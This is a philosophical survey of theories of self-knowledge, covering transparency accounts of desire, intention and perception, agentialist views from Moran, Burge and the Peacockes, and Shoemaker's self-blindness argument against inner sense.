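Ashwell herself suggests that people know their desires from how valuable things *appear* to them, which can differ from how valuable they judge them to be. I may believe my dentist that flossing is desirable and still see no appeal in it. Another glass of wine may look attractive although I am sure it would be a bad idea. This deals with the case of the children, but Ashwell admits that it probably gives up the economy that made transparency attractive. On the most plausible version, wanting something causes it to appear valuable, and people need an ability to see things as valuable as well as their ordinary ability to reason.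 Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, objects that Byrne's and Ashwell's accounts either fail to explain the authority people have about their desires or do not really base this knowledge on attention to the outside world.

### Intentions

Byrne thinks we can learn what we intend by asking a question about the world, "Will I do it?" Once he has decided to go to a dinner party, he can answer "I will go" and infer that he intends to go. He does not use the question "Is it the best option?" here either, because someone mixing a drink may know that she intends to pour the vodka before the orange juice while thinking that either order would do.

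People often expect to do things that they do not intend. A student who has skipped the lectures knows that he will fail the exam, and a marathon runner knows that she will wear down her shoes, but neither intends to. Byrne points out that both base their predictions on evidence, whereas someone who has decided to go to a party does not need evidence to say that she will go. He therefore adds that people do not infer an intention from a prediction if they believe that the prediction rests on good evidence. This requires them to know something about their own beliefs, but Byrne thinks he has already explained how they know that.

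He calls this a first attempt, and it seems to need more work. An actor might have a hunch that she will trip on stage tonight and admit that she has no evidence for it. Under Byrne's rule, she could still conclude that she intends to trip. Conversely, a smoker who has failed to give up six times may know that she intends to stop tomorrow, yet answer "probably not" when she asks herself "Will I stop?" Sarah Paul, whom Tang quotes, thinks that "intentions just aren't transparent enough". In her view, people can know what they intend from what they have decided to do.

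### Perceptual experience

In Evans's procedure for perception, a person finds out how things look to her by asking "How are things around me?" and considering what she would judge if she set aside whatever she knew from other sources. She then puts "it seems to me that" in front of the answer. Otherwise, if she saw a stick half under water and knew it was straight, she would answer that it was straight, even though it looked bent. But to set the right things aside, she must be able to separate what she can tell by looking from what she knows in other ways, and that already seems to take some knowledge of her own mind.

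Byrne's account is about knowing what one sees. A tomato's being nearby does not show that I see it, since it may be in the fridge. The premise from which I conclude that I see a tomato therefore also describes the visible scene, for example that something red and round is on the right and that it is a tomato. The stick is a problem here too, because I know that I see a stick but do not seem to believe that anything bent is there. Byrne answers that visual experience always involves believing what it presents, so I have contradictory beliefs about the stick, and my belief that it is straight suppresses my belief that it is bent. Kang replies in *Premium economy* that the suppressed belief would have to be too weak to affect what I say or do, yet strong enough for me to reason from.

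Boyle thinks that seeing a cat already involves an implicit awareness of seeing it, which you make explicit when you go from "this cat is yellow" to "I see a yellow cat". Kang finds this kind of awareness hard to pin down, and proposes that if you attend to something, your experience itself gives you justification for believing that you see it. You can have this justification without believing that the stick is bent, and it would usually be irrational to judge "I do not see that" while attending to the stick. This avoids the contradiction, but it keeps only the part of transparency that the direction of your attention provides, since you attend to the stick but no longer learn about your mind by answering a question about it. Kang would treat pain similarly, on the grounds that someone with a headache attends to her head, which is part of the external world.

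### One method or several?

Byrne argues that people use a single method to know their different mental states. If they used separate mechanisms, one could fail while the others kept working. Someone might know her beliefs in the ordinary way, but have to infer from her scratching that she probably had an itch. There seem to be no such people. A single inner scanner would also explain this, but Byrne thinks that people need only their ordinary ability to reason, because nobody seems to have lost first-person access to their mind while keeping that ability.

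Pluralists hold that people have several first-person methods and use different ones for different states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the main theories of self-knowledge were often meant to explain knowledge of different states, such as present experiences or beliefs and intentions, so more than one of them could be right. But pluralism is a less simple explanation of self-knowledge, which seems to call for a single one. A pluralist could reduce this disadvantage by saying that all the methods depend on a more basic one, which might also explain why they do not fail separately.

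Byrne's theory is less uniform than it sounds. On his account, people always reason from the world to the mind, but the rule for desires has an exception that requires them to know their intentions, and the rule for intentions has an exception that requires them to know their beliefs. It is also unclear whether one method is enough even for belief. If Gertler is right about Nick, Nick needs to think about salt to learn that he believes it is harmless, and to notice his own dread to learn that he also believes it is not harmless.

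## Does self-knowledge come from making up one's own mind?

When Nick considers the question and concludes that spilling salt is harmless, he makes up his mind, which nobody else can do for him. Dretske, Byrne and Fernández attach no special importance to this act in their accounts of self-knowledge. They explain self-knowledge by inference, safety or reliable grounds, much as one might explain knowledge of the weather. Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, calls such accounts empiricist and their opponents agentialists. Agentialists hold that, in the central cases, people are entitled to their beliefs about their own attitudes because they are rational agents, who form and change those attitudes for reasons. Both sides can accept the transparency method, but they disagree about why its results count as knowledge.

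### Moran's argument

Richard Moran gave the best-known version of this view in his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), he distinguishes theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. "What was I about to do?" is theoretical, because I answer it by discovering an intention I already had. "What am I going to do now?" is deliberative, because I answer it by deciding. "Do I believe that p?" can be either kind of question. When someone answers it by considering whether p, and so by making up her mind, Moran says that she avows the belief.

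Moran still has to explain why she may answer a question about herself by thinking about something else. His explanation is clearest in a reply to his critics (Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*), where the question is whether he believes that his neighbours own a dog. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can reason, which means that they can reach conclusions by weighing reasons.
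2. Someone who is weighing the reasons for and against p has to assume that her conclusion will be what she believes. If she thought that something else would fix her belief, she would have no point in weighing them.
3. Since rational thought is impossible without this assumption, she is entitled to make it, as long as her reasons really do determine what she believes.
4. If they do, then in settling whether p she also settles whether she believes that p.
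5. So she is entitled to answer "do I believe that p?" by considering whether p, and needs no evidence about herself.

Philosophers call this a transcendental argument: we plainly do something, we could not do it without a certain assumption, and so we may rely on that assumption. Such arguments are risky because people can need an assumption that is false. An exhausted climber, for example, may be unable to keep going unless he assumes that the hut is close, even if it is far away. Moran's assumption is harder to give up, since anyone who tried to reason her way out of it would be relying on it as she did so. But that seems to show only that she can't coherently doubt it while she is reasoning, not that it is true of her. Step 3 therefore makes her entitlement depend on its being true.

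Moran claims less than critics have sometimes supposed. He agrees that people form most of their beliefs without deliberating. When he opens his eyes in the kitchen, he can't help believing that things are lying around. But if someone had told him that he was in an experiment and that what he saw would be unreal, he might well not believe his eyes. This responsiveness to reasons is all he means by calling belief active. He also doesn't think that deliberation makes people aware of their beliefs. I can work out whether the neighbours have a dog without thinking about my own mind. His account explains how I can answer when I ask what I believe, so, like Byrne's, it does not imply that beliefs are self-intimating.

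Antonia Peacocke, in *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, objects that Moran takes the assumption in step 2 to be false quite often. A friend who knows you well might see that your deliberation hasn't changed your real opinion, while you have to assume that it has settled what you believe, so the assumption would put you in a worse position than your friend. This objection seems overstated, because although Moran says that most beliefs do not come from deliberation, he thinks that when people do deliberate, they ordinarily believe what they conclude. Peacocke's other objection is harder to answer. To use the assumption, it seems you would have to know what your reasons for and against p are and that you are treating them as reasons, and Moran does not explain how you know this.

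### Does Moran ask too much of ordinary people?

According to O'Brien (2003), in *Moran on Agency and Self-knowledge*, Moran uses "authority" to mean both knowing best what one believes and having one's beliefs be up to oneself. He needs to show how the second leads to the first. On O'Brien's reading, the link is the person's understanding of deliberation. A person deliberating about p knows that whatever she concludes will be her belief about p, so she can put "I believe that" in front of her conclusion.

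O'Brien thinks this demands too much reflection, and borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A small boy wonders where his teddy is. He thinks it must be in the cupboard, where it usually goes, but then remembers that Auntie is staying and keeps putting things in the wrong places. He says, "I believe that teddy could be anywhere." The boy only partly grasps what a belief is. He often fails tests of predicting what someone with a false belief will do, and he has no views about how deliberation leads to belief. Yet O'Brien finds it natural to say that he knows his own mind as immediately as an adult does.

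The objection also applies to most adults, who have never considered how deliberation is related to belief. It therefore doesn't depend on the boy, who might not be talking about his mind at all, since small children may say "I believe" just to sound less certain about the teddy. Moran does seem to require some understanding of the relation between deliberation and belief, because he writes that a person is entitled to answer in this way insofar as he does so "from the understanding that" his view of the reasons determines his belief.

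Dropping the requirement creates the opposite problem. Suppose the boy is entitled to say what he believes simply because deliberation does in fact produce belief. He was thinking about a teddy and knows nothing about this connection, so it is unclear how the connection could give him self-knowledge. O'Brien suggests that anyone who deliberates has a practical awareness of doing so, an awareness of several possible answers and of the reasons leading to one of them. The boy shows this awareness in his ability to follow those reasons, and he doesn't need the concepts to describe it. She admits that someone would still have to show that such awareness is possible.

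### Burge's juror

Tyler Burge starts from the obligations of a rational person, who ought to make her beliefs fit her evidence and remove contradictions among them. To do so, she sometimes has to reason critically about her beliefs, and for that she needs judgements about what they are. Burge argued in 1996 that such norms could not apply to her unless she was entitled to those judgements. He uses "entitlement" to mean a warrant that someone can have without being able to explain or even understand it, so he does not have to require the reflection that troubled O'Brien. According to Gertler, this entitlement requires that the judgement be reliable and that the person be permitted to make it. The person is permitted to make it because she could not meet her obligations otherwise.

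An empiricist can agree that if people ought to reason critically, they must be able to, and so must have some way of knowing what they believe. David Armstrong accepted something similar and concluded that the brain must scan itself. Burge therefore needs the further premise that critical reasoning requires a kind of self-knowledge that rests on neither evidence nor a merely reliable mechanism.

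Burge supports it with the case of a juror who knows that he believes the defendant is guilty. The juror realises that the evidence is weak and that he ought to suspend judgement, but he still has the belief. He now has to ask how to get rid of it, as he might with hiccups. Burge denies that this is critical reasoning, in which seeing that a belief is unjustified removes it at once. Burge thinks the juror has this trouble because he knows his belief as an observer would, as one more object he has come across. Observers are also open to what Burge calls brute errors, in which someone's senses mislead him only because physical circumstances are unfortunate. According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, Burge holds that judgements about one's own mind must be immune to brute errors to play their part in critical reasoning.

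Gertler replies by adding a second juror. Both jurors believe that the defendant is guilty, and both learn that they believe this in the same empirical way. Each pictures the defendant, notices that he seems guilty, and infers the belief from that. Both then see that the evidence is weak. One juror stops believing immediately, but the other has to repeatedly imagine the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime until the belief fades. Only the juror who stops immediately reasons critically in Burge's sense, but both knew about their original belief in the same way. They differ in whether their reasons can change the belief directly once they know about it.

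Gertler compares this with Sebastian Gallegos, a US Marine corporal who lost an arm in Afghanistan. To bend his new mechanical arm, he had to think about flexing a biceps that was no longer there. Before his injury, seeing an officer would have been enough to make him salute, but while learning to use the new arm, he would have had to consider how to raise it. He had lost the ability to act directly on his reasons, which the second juror also lacks. Nobody would explain Gallegos's difficulty by saying that he knew about his arm in the wrong way.

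Gertler's more general objection is that agentialists describe the wrong direction of control. I know where my dog is only if my belief about him depends on where he is. Agency concerns how a person affects her attitudes, and control does not by itself bring knowledge. George Wilson had put a similar point to Moran. When I say "dinosaur" I control the movements of my mouth, but I couldn't tell you what they are. Moran answers that he claimed only that making up one's mind allows a person to answer a question about her mind if she asks it, not that it produces self-knowledge. This answers Wilson's example but not Gertler's objection, because an empiricist can explain the person's answer too. The first juror can infer from the weakness of the evidence that she no longer believes the defendant is guilty, and the inference is reliable because her beliefs follow her reasons. Agency then helps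 to explain why the method works, but it doesn't provide a special kind of warrant. Gertler does not claim to have refuted agentialism, but she does seem to have shown that the juror example gives no reason to accept it.

### Can someone have a commitment without knowing it?

Akeel Bilgrami makes a stronger claim than Moran or Burge, and it would make beliefs self-intimating. He thinks of a belief as a commitment. In a passage from his 2006 book quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that people with a commitment must be prepared to criticise themselves when they fail to live up to it, and to try to do better. He concludes that "we cannot therefore have commitments without believing that we have them."

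Bilgrami's account handles Nick's case neatly. Nick is annoyed with himself when he throws salt over his shoulder, and he would not reproach himself for forgetting to. So he is committed to the view that salt is harmless, and knows that he is, but he is not committed to the superstition. Bilgrami can say that the superstition is a mere disposition, which his claim does not cover, but then the claim covers only part of what people ordinarily call belief. It also seems to leave out the beliefs of dogs, since dogs do not criticise themselves for being inconsistent.

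Even for commitments, the argument may fail. Suppose Maria believes her brother is honest but has never thought about whether she believes it. One day she catches herself checking his receipts. If someone asked her why, she might well say that it was silly, since she trusts him. She was prepared all along to criticise herself, but she needed a belief about her own belief only when she came to do it. Being prepared to do something does not usually require already having everything one will need to do it, so Bilgrami would have to show that self-criticism is an exception.

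### Awareness inside the belief

Boyle agrees with Bilgrami that a rational person is never simply unaware of what she consciously believes, but he does not think this awareness requires a second belief about the first. Suppose a detective is convinced that the butler did it, while her colleague is only supposing so. The detective treats his guilt as settled and prepares to arrest him, while her colleague looks for ways to test the hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boyle argued in 2019 that nobody could deliberate without some awareness of this difference. The detective must be aware that the question is closed for her, so she is tacitly aware of her belief even though her attention is entirely on the butler.

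On the more usual view, the detective's belief about the butler and her belief that she has it are two states. Boyle holds that there is only one state, and that awareness of it is part of being in it consciously. In *Transparency and Reflection* (2024), he uses Jean-Paul Sartre's term "nonpositional consciousness" for this awareness, because it does not have the belief as its object. By reflecting, the detective can make the awareness explicit and think "I believe that the butler did it", and she has a higher-order belief only once she does so. If Boyle is right, a rational agent could fail to believe that she is in a state without being wholly ignorant of it.

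Byrne doubts that Boyle has shown that any such awareness exists. Suppose I have decided to go shopping. I look up the bus times and arrange my afternoon around the trip. I would think about the same trip differently if I expected someone to force me to go. Boyle takes such differences as evidence that I understand my thought "I am going to go shopping" as expressing a decision. Byrne replies that they are evidence only that the thought *does* express a decision. My intention can cause me to look up the bus times whether or not I am aware of having it.

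Boyle himself raises a further difficulty about how much the tacit awareness contains. If it contains too little, it can't justify the detective in saying what she believes. Byrne compares someone who sees a pig writhing under a blanket. He is aware of the pig, but could only guess that it is a pig. If the awareness contains enough to justify her, it already looks like knowledge, and reflection adds nothing. Boyle answers that reflection puts into concepts an understanding that the detective was already using. This is a possible middle position, but it presupposes that she was using such an understanding, which Byrne disputes.

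People are also sometimes surprised to find that they have a belief. In an earlier paper, Boyle said that even when someone cannot consciously access a belief, she still knows that she has it. Antonia Peacocke finds this deeply counterintuitive. Restricting the view to conscious beliefs avoids the difficulty but doesn't explain how people know about their other beliefs.

### A judgement as a reason

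Christopher Peacocke puts less weight on agency and more on the act of judging. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, consciously judging that it is snowing gives me a reason to believe that I believe it. This avoids a difficulty with Byrne's inferential account, since the judgement, unlike the snow, is a fact about me. It is also relevant to what I believe, because judging is "the fundamental way to form a belief", as anyone with the concept of belief grasps at least implicitly. Consciously remembering that it snowed can also give me a reason to believe that I believe it did. Sarah Paul's view that people know their intentions from their decisions is similar, since deciding to do something normally suffices for intending to do it.

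If I first had to notice my judgement, Peacocke would need to explain how I noticed it. He therefore says that the judgement itself is my reason, and that I need no separate awareness of it. In the same way, an itch can be someone's reason for scratching without her first observing that she itches.

Annalisa Coliva objects that judgements are not accessible enough to serve as reasons. If the words "things will look up" go through my mind, I may be judging that they will or only wishing it, and Coliva thinks I can't tell which from how the thought feels. An itch, by contrast, has a recognizable feel. Conor McHugh replies that judging does have a characteristic feel in the cases where people have ordinary self-knowledge. This disagreement is hard to settle because each side relies on introspection, and people may differ in what they find.

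Peacocke could instead deny that I have to tell judgements from wishes by how they feel. It may be enough that my judgements lead me to ascribe beliefs to myself and my wishes do not. But that comes close to saying that I have a reliable tendency to move from judging to self-ascription, which makes it less clear why the judgement counts as my *reason* for the self-ascription. Nicholas Silins defends the account differently, by appealing to the irrationality of Moorean judgements.

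### One act that is both

Antonia Peacocke thinks that a single mental act can be both the judgement and the self-ascription, and that all these accounts go wrong in looking for a step from one to the other. In her example, you are writing a scene in which the actor Idris Elba pays Lupita Nyong'o a compliment. You need a reply for Nyong'o, and you think of "You flatter me!" Because you were looking for something she could say, thinking of the sentence already *is* thinking of something she could say, and you don't have to go on to conclude that she could say it. Peacocke calls this an embedded mental action.

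Some tasks require a particular kind of act. To think of something you have learned about Abraham Lincoln, you have to make a judgement, for example that he was born in Kentucky. Imagining things about him isn't enough, because people can learn only what is true. Since you set out to find something you had learned, when you judge that he was born in Kentucky you already take that to be something you learned.

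According to Peacocke, answering "do I believe that p?" works similarly. You set out to ascribe a belief to yourself by judging whether p, understanding in advance that you will believe whatever you judge. When you then judge that p, you also judge that you believe it, with no further step needed.

She argues that the self-ascription must be true because nobody can judge that p without believing it at least for that moment. A belief can last only a second or two. Someone rushing through an airport sees "34B" on her boarding pass and sets off for gate 34B, then realises that this is her seat number. Until then, she believed that her gate was 34B.

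Peacocke also has to explain why the self-ascription is warranted. Part of her answer is that people who do something intentionally know, at least roughly, what they are doing. If you set out to judge whether it will rain, you are aware of doing that sort of thing rather than, say, imagining rain, even if you have no word for the difference. You must also have the concept of belief. When asked what he believes, Peacocke's character Erraticus sometimes makes a supposition and reports that. If he happens to make a judgement instead, he gets the right answer by luck, because he doesn't understand that he should answer the question by making a judgement.

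This gives Peacocke an answer to Coliva, since you can tell a judgement from a wish by what you set out to do rather than by how it feels. But people do not always do what they set out to do. A father who asks himself whether his son will pass his exams may intend to judge the matter honestly and produce only a hope. Peacocke can say that he has not really used the method, so his case does not count as a failure of it, but the father cannot tell that he has not used it. To explain how people know their beliefs, her account also assumes that they are aware of their mental acts, so part of the puzzle about self-knowledge may remain as a puzzle about that awareness.

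The guarantee of truth covers only the moment of judging. Christopher Peacocke described a woman who judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but whose hiring decisions show that she doesn't really believe it. Antonia Peacocke replies that the woman does believe it at the moments when she judges it, and may also believe the opposite. Even if this is right, the woman's colleagues will want to know what she believes when she is reading applications. Antonia Peacocke accepts that people often care more about such lasting beliefs, and that her method is fallible for them.

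### Attitudes that resist deliberation

Some attitudes do not change when people make up their minds. A man with a phobia of dogs may be sure that his neighbour's old spaniel is harmless and still be afraid of it. If he tried to tell whether he was afraid of the dog by asking whether it was dangerous, he would wrongly conclude that he was not. Moran accepts this, and never held that people can know their minds only by avowal. The man can still take responsibility for his fear, for instance by trying to cure it, but he has to manage it rather than reconsider it as he would a conclusion.

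Victoria McGeer's version of agentialism extends beyond attitudes that people hold for reasons. On her view, saying "I want to go to the beach" commits me to acting as someone with that desire would, and I can then make my statement true by going when I have the chance. This may work for some desires, but it does not help with the phobia. The man cannot make "I'm not afraid of dogs" true by resolving to act accordingly, because he might stroke the spaniel and still be terrified.

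Agentialists tend to say that people know such attitudes only as observers of themselves. This may be true of Nick's superstition, or of the hiring manager's low opinion of foreign degrees, which she might discover only by looking back at whom she has hired. But it seems wrong about the man's fear of the dog. He knows he is afraid as immediately as he knows what he thinks about the spaniel, without having to watch himself cross the road or count his heartbeats. Yet he never made up his mind to be afraid and would gladly stop.

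## Could a rational agent be unable to know its own mind?

The man who is afraid of his neighbour's spaniel never decided to be afraid, yet he knows that he is. A simple explanation, known as the inner sense theory, is that something in him detects his fear, much as his eyes detect the dog. David Armstrong gave a well-known version of the theory in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). Such a mechanism could presumably break down in someone who still reasoned perfectly well. Sydney Shoemaker argued that this is impossible, and that the inner sense theory is therefore false.

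### Armstrong's inner sense

Armstrong thinks of perception as acquiring beliefs about one's surroundings, and of introspection as acquiring beliefs about one's current mental states. In both cases, the thing one becomes aware of causes the awareness. Since he takes mental states to be brain states, he calls introspection a "self-scanning process in the brain". The scan is a different state from the one it detects. A further scan may detect the first, but the series ends with a scan that is itself undetected, so there is no infinite regress.

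People have no organ for introspection that they can point at things, as they can point their eyes, but Armstrong answers that this is also true of the sense that tells you, with your eyes shut, whether your legs are crossed. That sense also works only on your own body. He thinks that the privacy of introspection is likewise just a fact about how people are built, and that a telepath could be aware of someone else's anger as directly as of his own. The theory also allows that people can overlook their fear or mistake it for anger, just as a walker can overlook a bush or mistake it for a bear.

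In 2003, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich described a very simple mechanism of this kind (quoted in a 2015 MIT seminar handout). It copies a belief, such as "it is raining", puts "I believe that" in front of the copy, and stores the result as a new belief. This is like Byrne's doxastic schema, except that a special mechanism produces the new belief instead of ordinary reasoning. If the mechanism stopped working, a person could still believe that it was raining, take her umbrella and understand what beliefs are, but she would no longer form the belief that she believed it was raining.

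Armstrong himself may not be able to separate rationality from self-knowledge so completely. He also argued that purposeful thinking requires introspection, because someone doing a sum in her head must be aware of the stage she has reached to know what to do next. *Armstrong's Just-so Story about Consciousness* points out that this makes awareness of one's thoughts look like a requirement of rationality, which is what opponents of the self-scanning view tend to say. Armstrong could perhaps give up the argument about sums, since the person may need only the thought "that makes fifty-six, so carry the five" to continue, and that thought is about numbers, not her mind.

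### What self-blindness would be

Shoemaker calls this inability self-blindness. A self-blind person is as intelligent and rational as anyone else and has the concepts of belief, pain and so on, but she can learn about her own mental states only in the ways other people could, such as by watching what she does. She is like a blind person who knows that a door is red because someone told her. A dog that has no concept of belief is not self-blind, and neither is a soldier who notices his wound only after the battle, because everyone overlooks some of their mental states. Parrott (2017) stresses in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* that a self-blind person would have no first-person access at all.

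In *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II*, first published in 1994, Shoemaker rejects the "Cartesian" view that the mind is transparent to itself, so that people always know what state they are in. He also rejects what he calls the broad perceptual model, on which our mental states cause our beliefs about them and could exist even if we had no means of knowing about them. He argues against the second of these claims. If mental states are independent of our access to them in this way, he thinks, self-blindness must be possible.

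### The case of George

Shoemaker asks us to imagine George, who is self-blind about his beliefs. One would expect George to give himself away. If he sees that it is raining but has no evidence that he believes it, he might say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Shoemaker replies that George is rational and understands what belief is, so he will see that something is wrong with this sentence and avoid it. He will also see that he should answer yes to "Do you believe that it is raining?" whenever he would answer yes to "Is it raining?"

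George can also learn to say "I believe the keys are in my office" when he has only a hunch. He can even find reasons to volunteer what he believes. Suppose he thinks the bridge is closed and plans to drive the long way round. He knows that people who believe a bridge is closed do this, and that knowing his plans will help his passengers, so he tells them he believes the bridge is closed.

Shoemaker argues that nothing George says or does will distinguish him from someone with ordinary self-knowledge. If George were nevertheless self-blind, we could not be sure that the rest of us were not. Shoemaker finds this absurd, although some psychologists hold that people lack first-person access to their attitudes. He concludes that George knows his beliefs after all, and that we have failed to imagine a self-blind person.

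Shoemaker considers the objection that George's evidence might conflict. In an example from Byrne and Paul's *Shoemaker on self-blindness* (2015), the cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but George is leaving without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. His evidence about the weather indicates that it is raining, while his behaviour indicates that he doesn't believe it. This would puzzle George but not an ordinary person. Shoemaker answers that George's evidence about his beliefs should include the fact that he has this evidence of rain. Anyone who knew that he had seen the wet cat would conclude that he had merely mislaid his umbrella.

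But George has the wet cat as evidence only if he at least believes that the cat is wet. So, as Byrne and Paul point out, he must already know some of his beliefs to take account of the evidence he has. George might still avoid puzzlement by sticking to his rule and ignoring the umbrella. Questions about his confidence would be harder for him. Callum, the trainee doctor in Tang's example, knew how confident he was that a tumour was benign without knowing how strongly his evidence supported it. If George were asked how confident he was in Callum's position, it is not clear what question about the tumour he could answer instead.

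Even if George's behaviour were perfect, he might only be faking self-knowledge. Shoemaker was "tempted to say" that a creature has self-knowledge if everything is as if it does. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), another seminar handout, objects that people sometimes make up explanations of themselves and others usually take their word for it, so seeming to know is weak evidence of knowing. Parrott defends Shoemaker by pointing out that the argument depends on George's ability to reason from what he takes to be true to whatever it makes sense to do, including telling people what he believes, and not on his behaviour alone. George could have this ability and still lie or refuse to answer. Parrott's defence seems right. "Faking" is a strange word for what George does when he says that he believes it is raining, since he means it, what he says is true, and he has worked out why he should say it.

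### How might George know?

When George answers a question about his beliefs by thinking about the weather, he is using the transparency method. If Byrne is right that this method gives people knowledge, then George knows what he believes, by a method he could not use to find out what anyone else believes. Shoemaker would then be right that George is not self-blind, but this would be because George can reason about the world. It would not show whether beliefs are independent of beliefs about them.

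It also would not follow that other people lack an inner sense. Byrne and Paul suggest that George's reasoning might be a backup to such a sense. People with red-green colour blindness use cues other than normal colour vision to decide what to call red and green, so well that they usually don't know they are colour-blind until someone tests them. Even if they could pass every test, that would not show that nobody has normal colour vision.

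Kind's *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) also defends inner sense, but by arguing that Shoemaker fails to distinguish self-knowledge from introspective awareness. In her view, he overlooks the third-person evidence a self-blind person would have, which can explain why such a person would avoid Moorean sentences. For example, George might hear himself tell someone that it is raining and conclude, as any listener would, that he believes it. He would then have self-knowledge but still be self-blind.

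Either reply is enough to save inner sense from the argument. But George's evidence does not seem third-personal if he only has to think about the weather, since nobody else could find out what George believes by thinking about the weather. Kind's reply works best if George relies on what he hears himself say, which Shoemaker's George does not have to do.

Shoemaker could settle for a weaker conclusion. He writes that to explain the behaviour we take to show higher-order beliefs, we need only suppose that people have first-order beliefs and normal intelligence, rationality and concepts. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) suggests reading this as a question about why people would have evolved an extra sense if they could behave the same way without it. The question is fair, but it makes inner sense look unnecessary, not impossible.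 The argument also depends on finding a procedure like George's for other mental states. "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there" sounds as odd as a Moorean sentence. But the MIT handout also lists a sentence in which someone calls going for a run most desirable and then denies wanting to go, which many people could naturally say.

Shoemaker has another argument, which does not depend on what George says. A rational person removes inconsistencies from her beliefs, and he thinks that she must know what she believes to do this. One might object that the brain could make such corrections automatically. The MIT handout gives the reply that people also do things on purpose to resolve an inconsistency, such as running another experiment, and that these actions make sense only if they have beliefs about their beliefs. It seems doubtful that such actions require beliefs about beliefs. Suppose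 I think that a shop shuts at six, and at seven I see a customer come out with a full bag. I can read the sign on the door because I wonder when the shop shuts, without thinking about my beliefs.

### Pain and aspirin

Shoemaker argues that it is also impossible for a woman to have a headache but no first-person way of knowing that she has one, whether or not she dislikes the pain. If she dislikes it, she will presumably get an aspirin, as other people do. But she couldn't say why, and it is hard to see how she could act on a dislike of pain without believing that she is in pain. If she doesn't dislike it, the pain is unpleasant without being unpleasant to her. Shoemaker says of a man in this position that "his pains hurt, but they don't hurt him", and calls this nonsense. If it made sense, an activity we enjoy might be causing us agony without our noticing.

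Kimble, in *Inner Sense and the Broad Perceptual Model*, replies that it does make sense. He imagines rational creatures whose injuries cause sensations of painfulness that make them wince and groan, but who have no inner awareness of these sensations. But Shoemaker denies that a sensation could be painful without bothering whoever had it, so Kimble seems to assume what he needs to show. His more promising suggestion is that the creatures might dislike their pain and want it to stop, but be unaware of both the pain and wanting it to stop.

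A dog with a thorn in its paw seems to be in much the same position. The pain bothers it and it licks the paw, though it presumably has no belief that it is in pain. The woman's headache could bother her in the same way. It is harder to explain why she takes aspirin, because she must see some point in taking it. She might notice that she was rubbing her forehead and infer that she had a headache, but if the pain was really hurting her, it would be strange for her to need that evidence before she took the aspirin.

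The pain argument is stronger than the argument about George in one way. A pain very plausibly must bother whoever has it, while a belief need not feel like anything. And George can get by with reasoning about the weather, but the woman could not learn that her head hurts from reasoning of that kind. So if nobody could be self-blind about pain, the explanation probably has to do with pain itself. But the argument is weaker at a crucial point, because it supports the claim that she must *mind* her pain much better than the claim that she must *believe* she is in pain.

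Shoemaker also tries to extend the argument to visual experience, with less success. A white wall under a red light looks red, but someone who knows about the light judges that it is white. Imagine a woman whose brain makes this correction for her, so that she reaches the right judgement without knowing how the wall looks. If nobody tells her about the lighting, she will be unable to say how the wall looks, so unlike George she will reveal that she doesn't know. Shoemaker answers that she does not have visual experiences in the sense that we do. The University of Notre Dame guide reports finding no argument for this that does not assume his conclusion.

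### Shoemaker's constitutivism

On Shoemaker's account, a rational person cannot be self-blind because believing that she believes it is raining just is believing that it is raining, while being rational and having the concept of belief. The belief about the rain does not cause a separate higher-order belief. This is a form of constitutivism, the view that, in a rational agent with the right concepts, being in a state is part of what it is to believe that one is in it.

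Shoemaker supports this with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. He calls the brain state that plays this role the mental state's "core realization". The "total realization" is that brain state together with everything that enables it to play the role. He finds it plausible that a belief and the belief that one has it share a core realization, and that the second belief's total realization includes the first's.

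A committee vote works somewhat similarly. When the chair raises her hand, the committee's rules make this a vote. If the other members are tied and another rule lets the chair break the tie, the same raised hand is also the casting vote. Her vote doesn't produce the casting vote through a mechanism that might break. In the same way, Shoemaker thinks nothing has to carry information from a belief to the belief that one has it.

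Shoemaker's *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012) limits the claim to beliefs that are "available", meaning that the person is ready to assent to them, use them as premises and be guided by them. For example, Maria trusts her brother but has never thought about whether she believes that he is honest. On this view, she would already believe that she believes it, in the same dispositional way that she believes he is honest.

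On this view, people can wrongly believe that they lack a certain belief, but they cannot wrongly believe that they have one, because the belief itself is part of believing that they have it. This seems to conflict with cases like that of the woman who says she believes that foreign degrees are as good as her own country's but hires as if they were not. Shoemaker holds that people like her have contradictory beliefs. She does believe that the degrees are equally good, and is wrong only in thinking that this is her dominant belief, because she also has a stronger belief that foreign degrees are worse.

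This is a reasonable description of the woman, but it would not fit a variation on the case of Kate. Suppose Kate's therapist convinces her that she believes her mother is a liar, but Kate still accepts everything her mother tells her. Apart from what she says about herself, there is no sign that she believes her mother is a liar. Shoemaker would have to say either that she does believe it or that she doesn't really accept what her therapist told her. He could restrict his view to higher-order beliefs that do not come from testimony, but then a person could have the same higher-order belief without the part that is supposed to be essential to it.

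Stoljar makes a related objection in *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*. A person can believe that he is in a certain mental state without being rational. For instance, a man with wild delusions can still believe that he believes it is raining. So it is hard to see how being rational could be part of what this belief consists in. Shoemaker might answer that the belief can consist in different things in different people, but then he would be describing only how rational people have the belief, not what it is.

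### Would such beliefs be justified?

Stoljar also takes up an objection that M. G. F. Martin raised in 1998. On Shoemaker's view, a rational person who believes that it is raining, and meets certain background conditions, *must* believe that she believes it. But this does not show that her belief about her own mind is justified. Suppose that a certain brain tumour necessarily made anyone who had it believe that they had it. If a patient believed this before she had any symptoms or test results, her belief would be true and unavoidable, but unjustified. Armstrong has a similar problem, because a law of nature linking a state to the belief that one is in it does not seem enough to justify the belief either.

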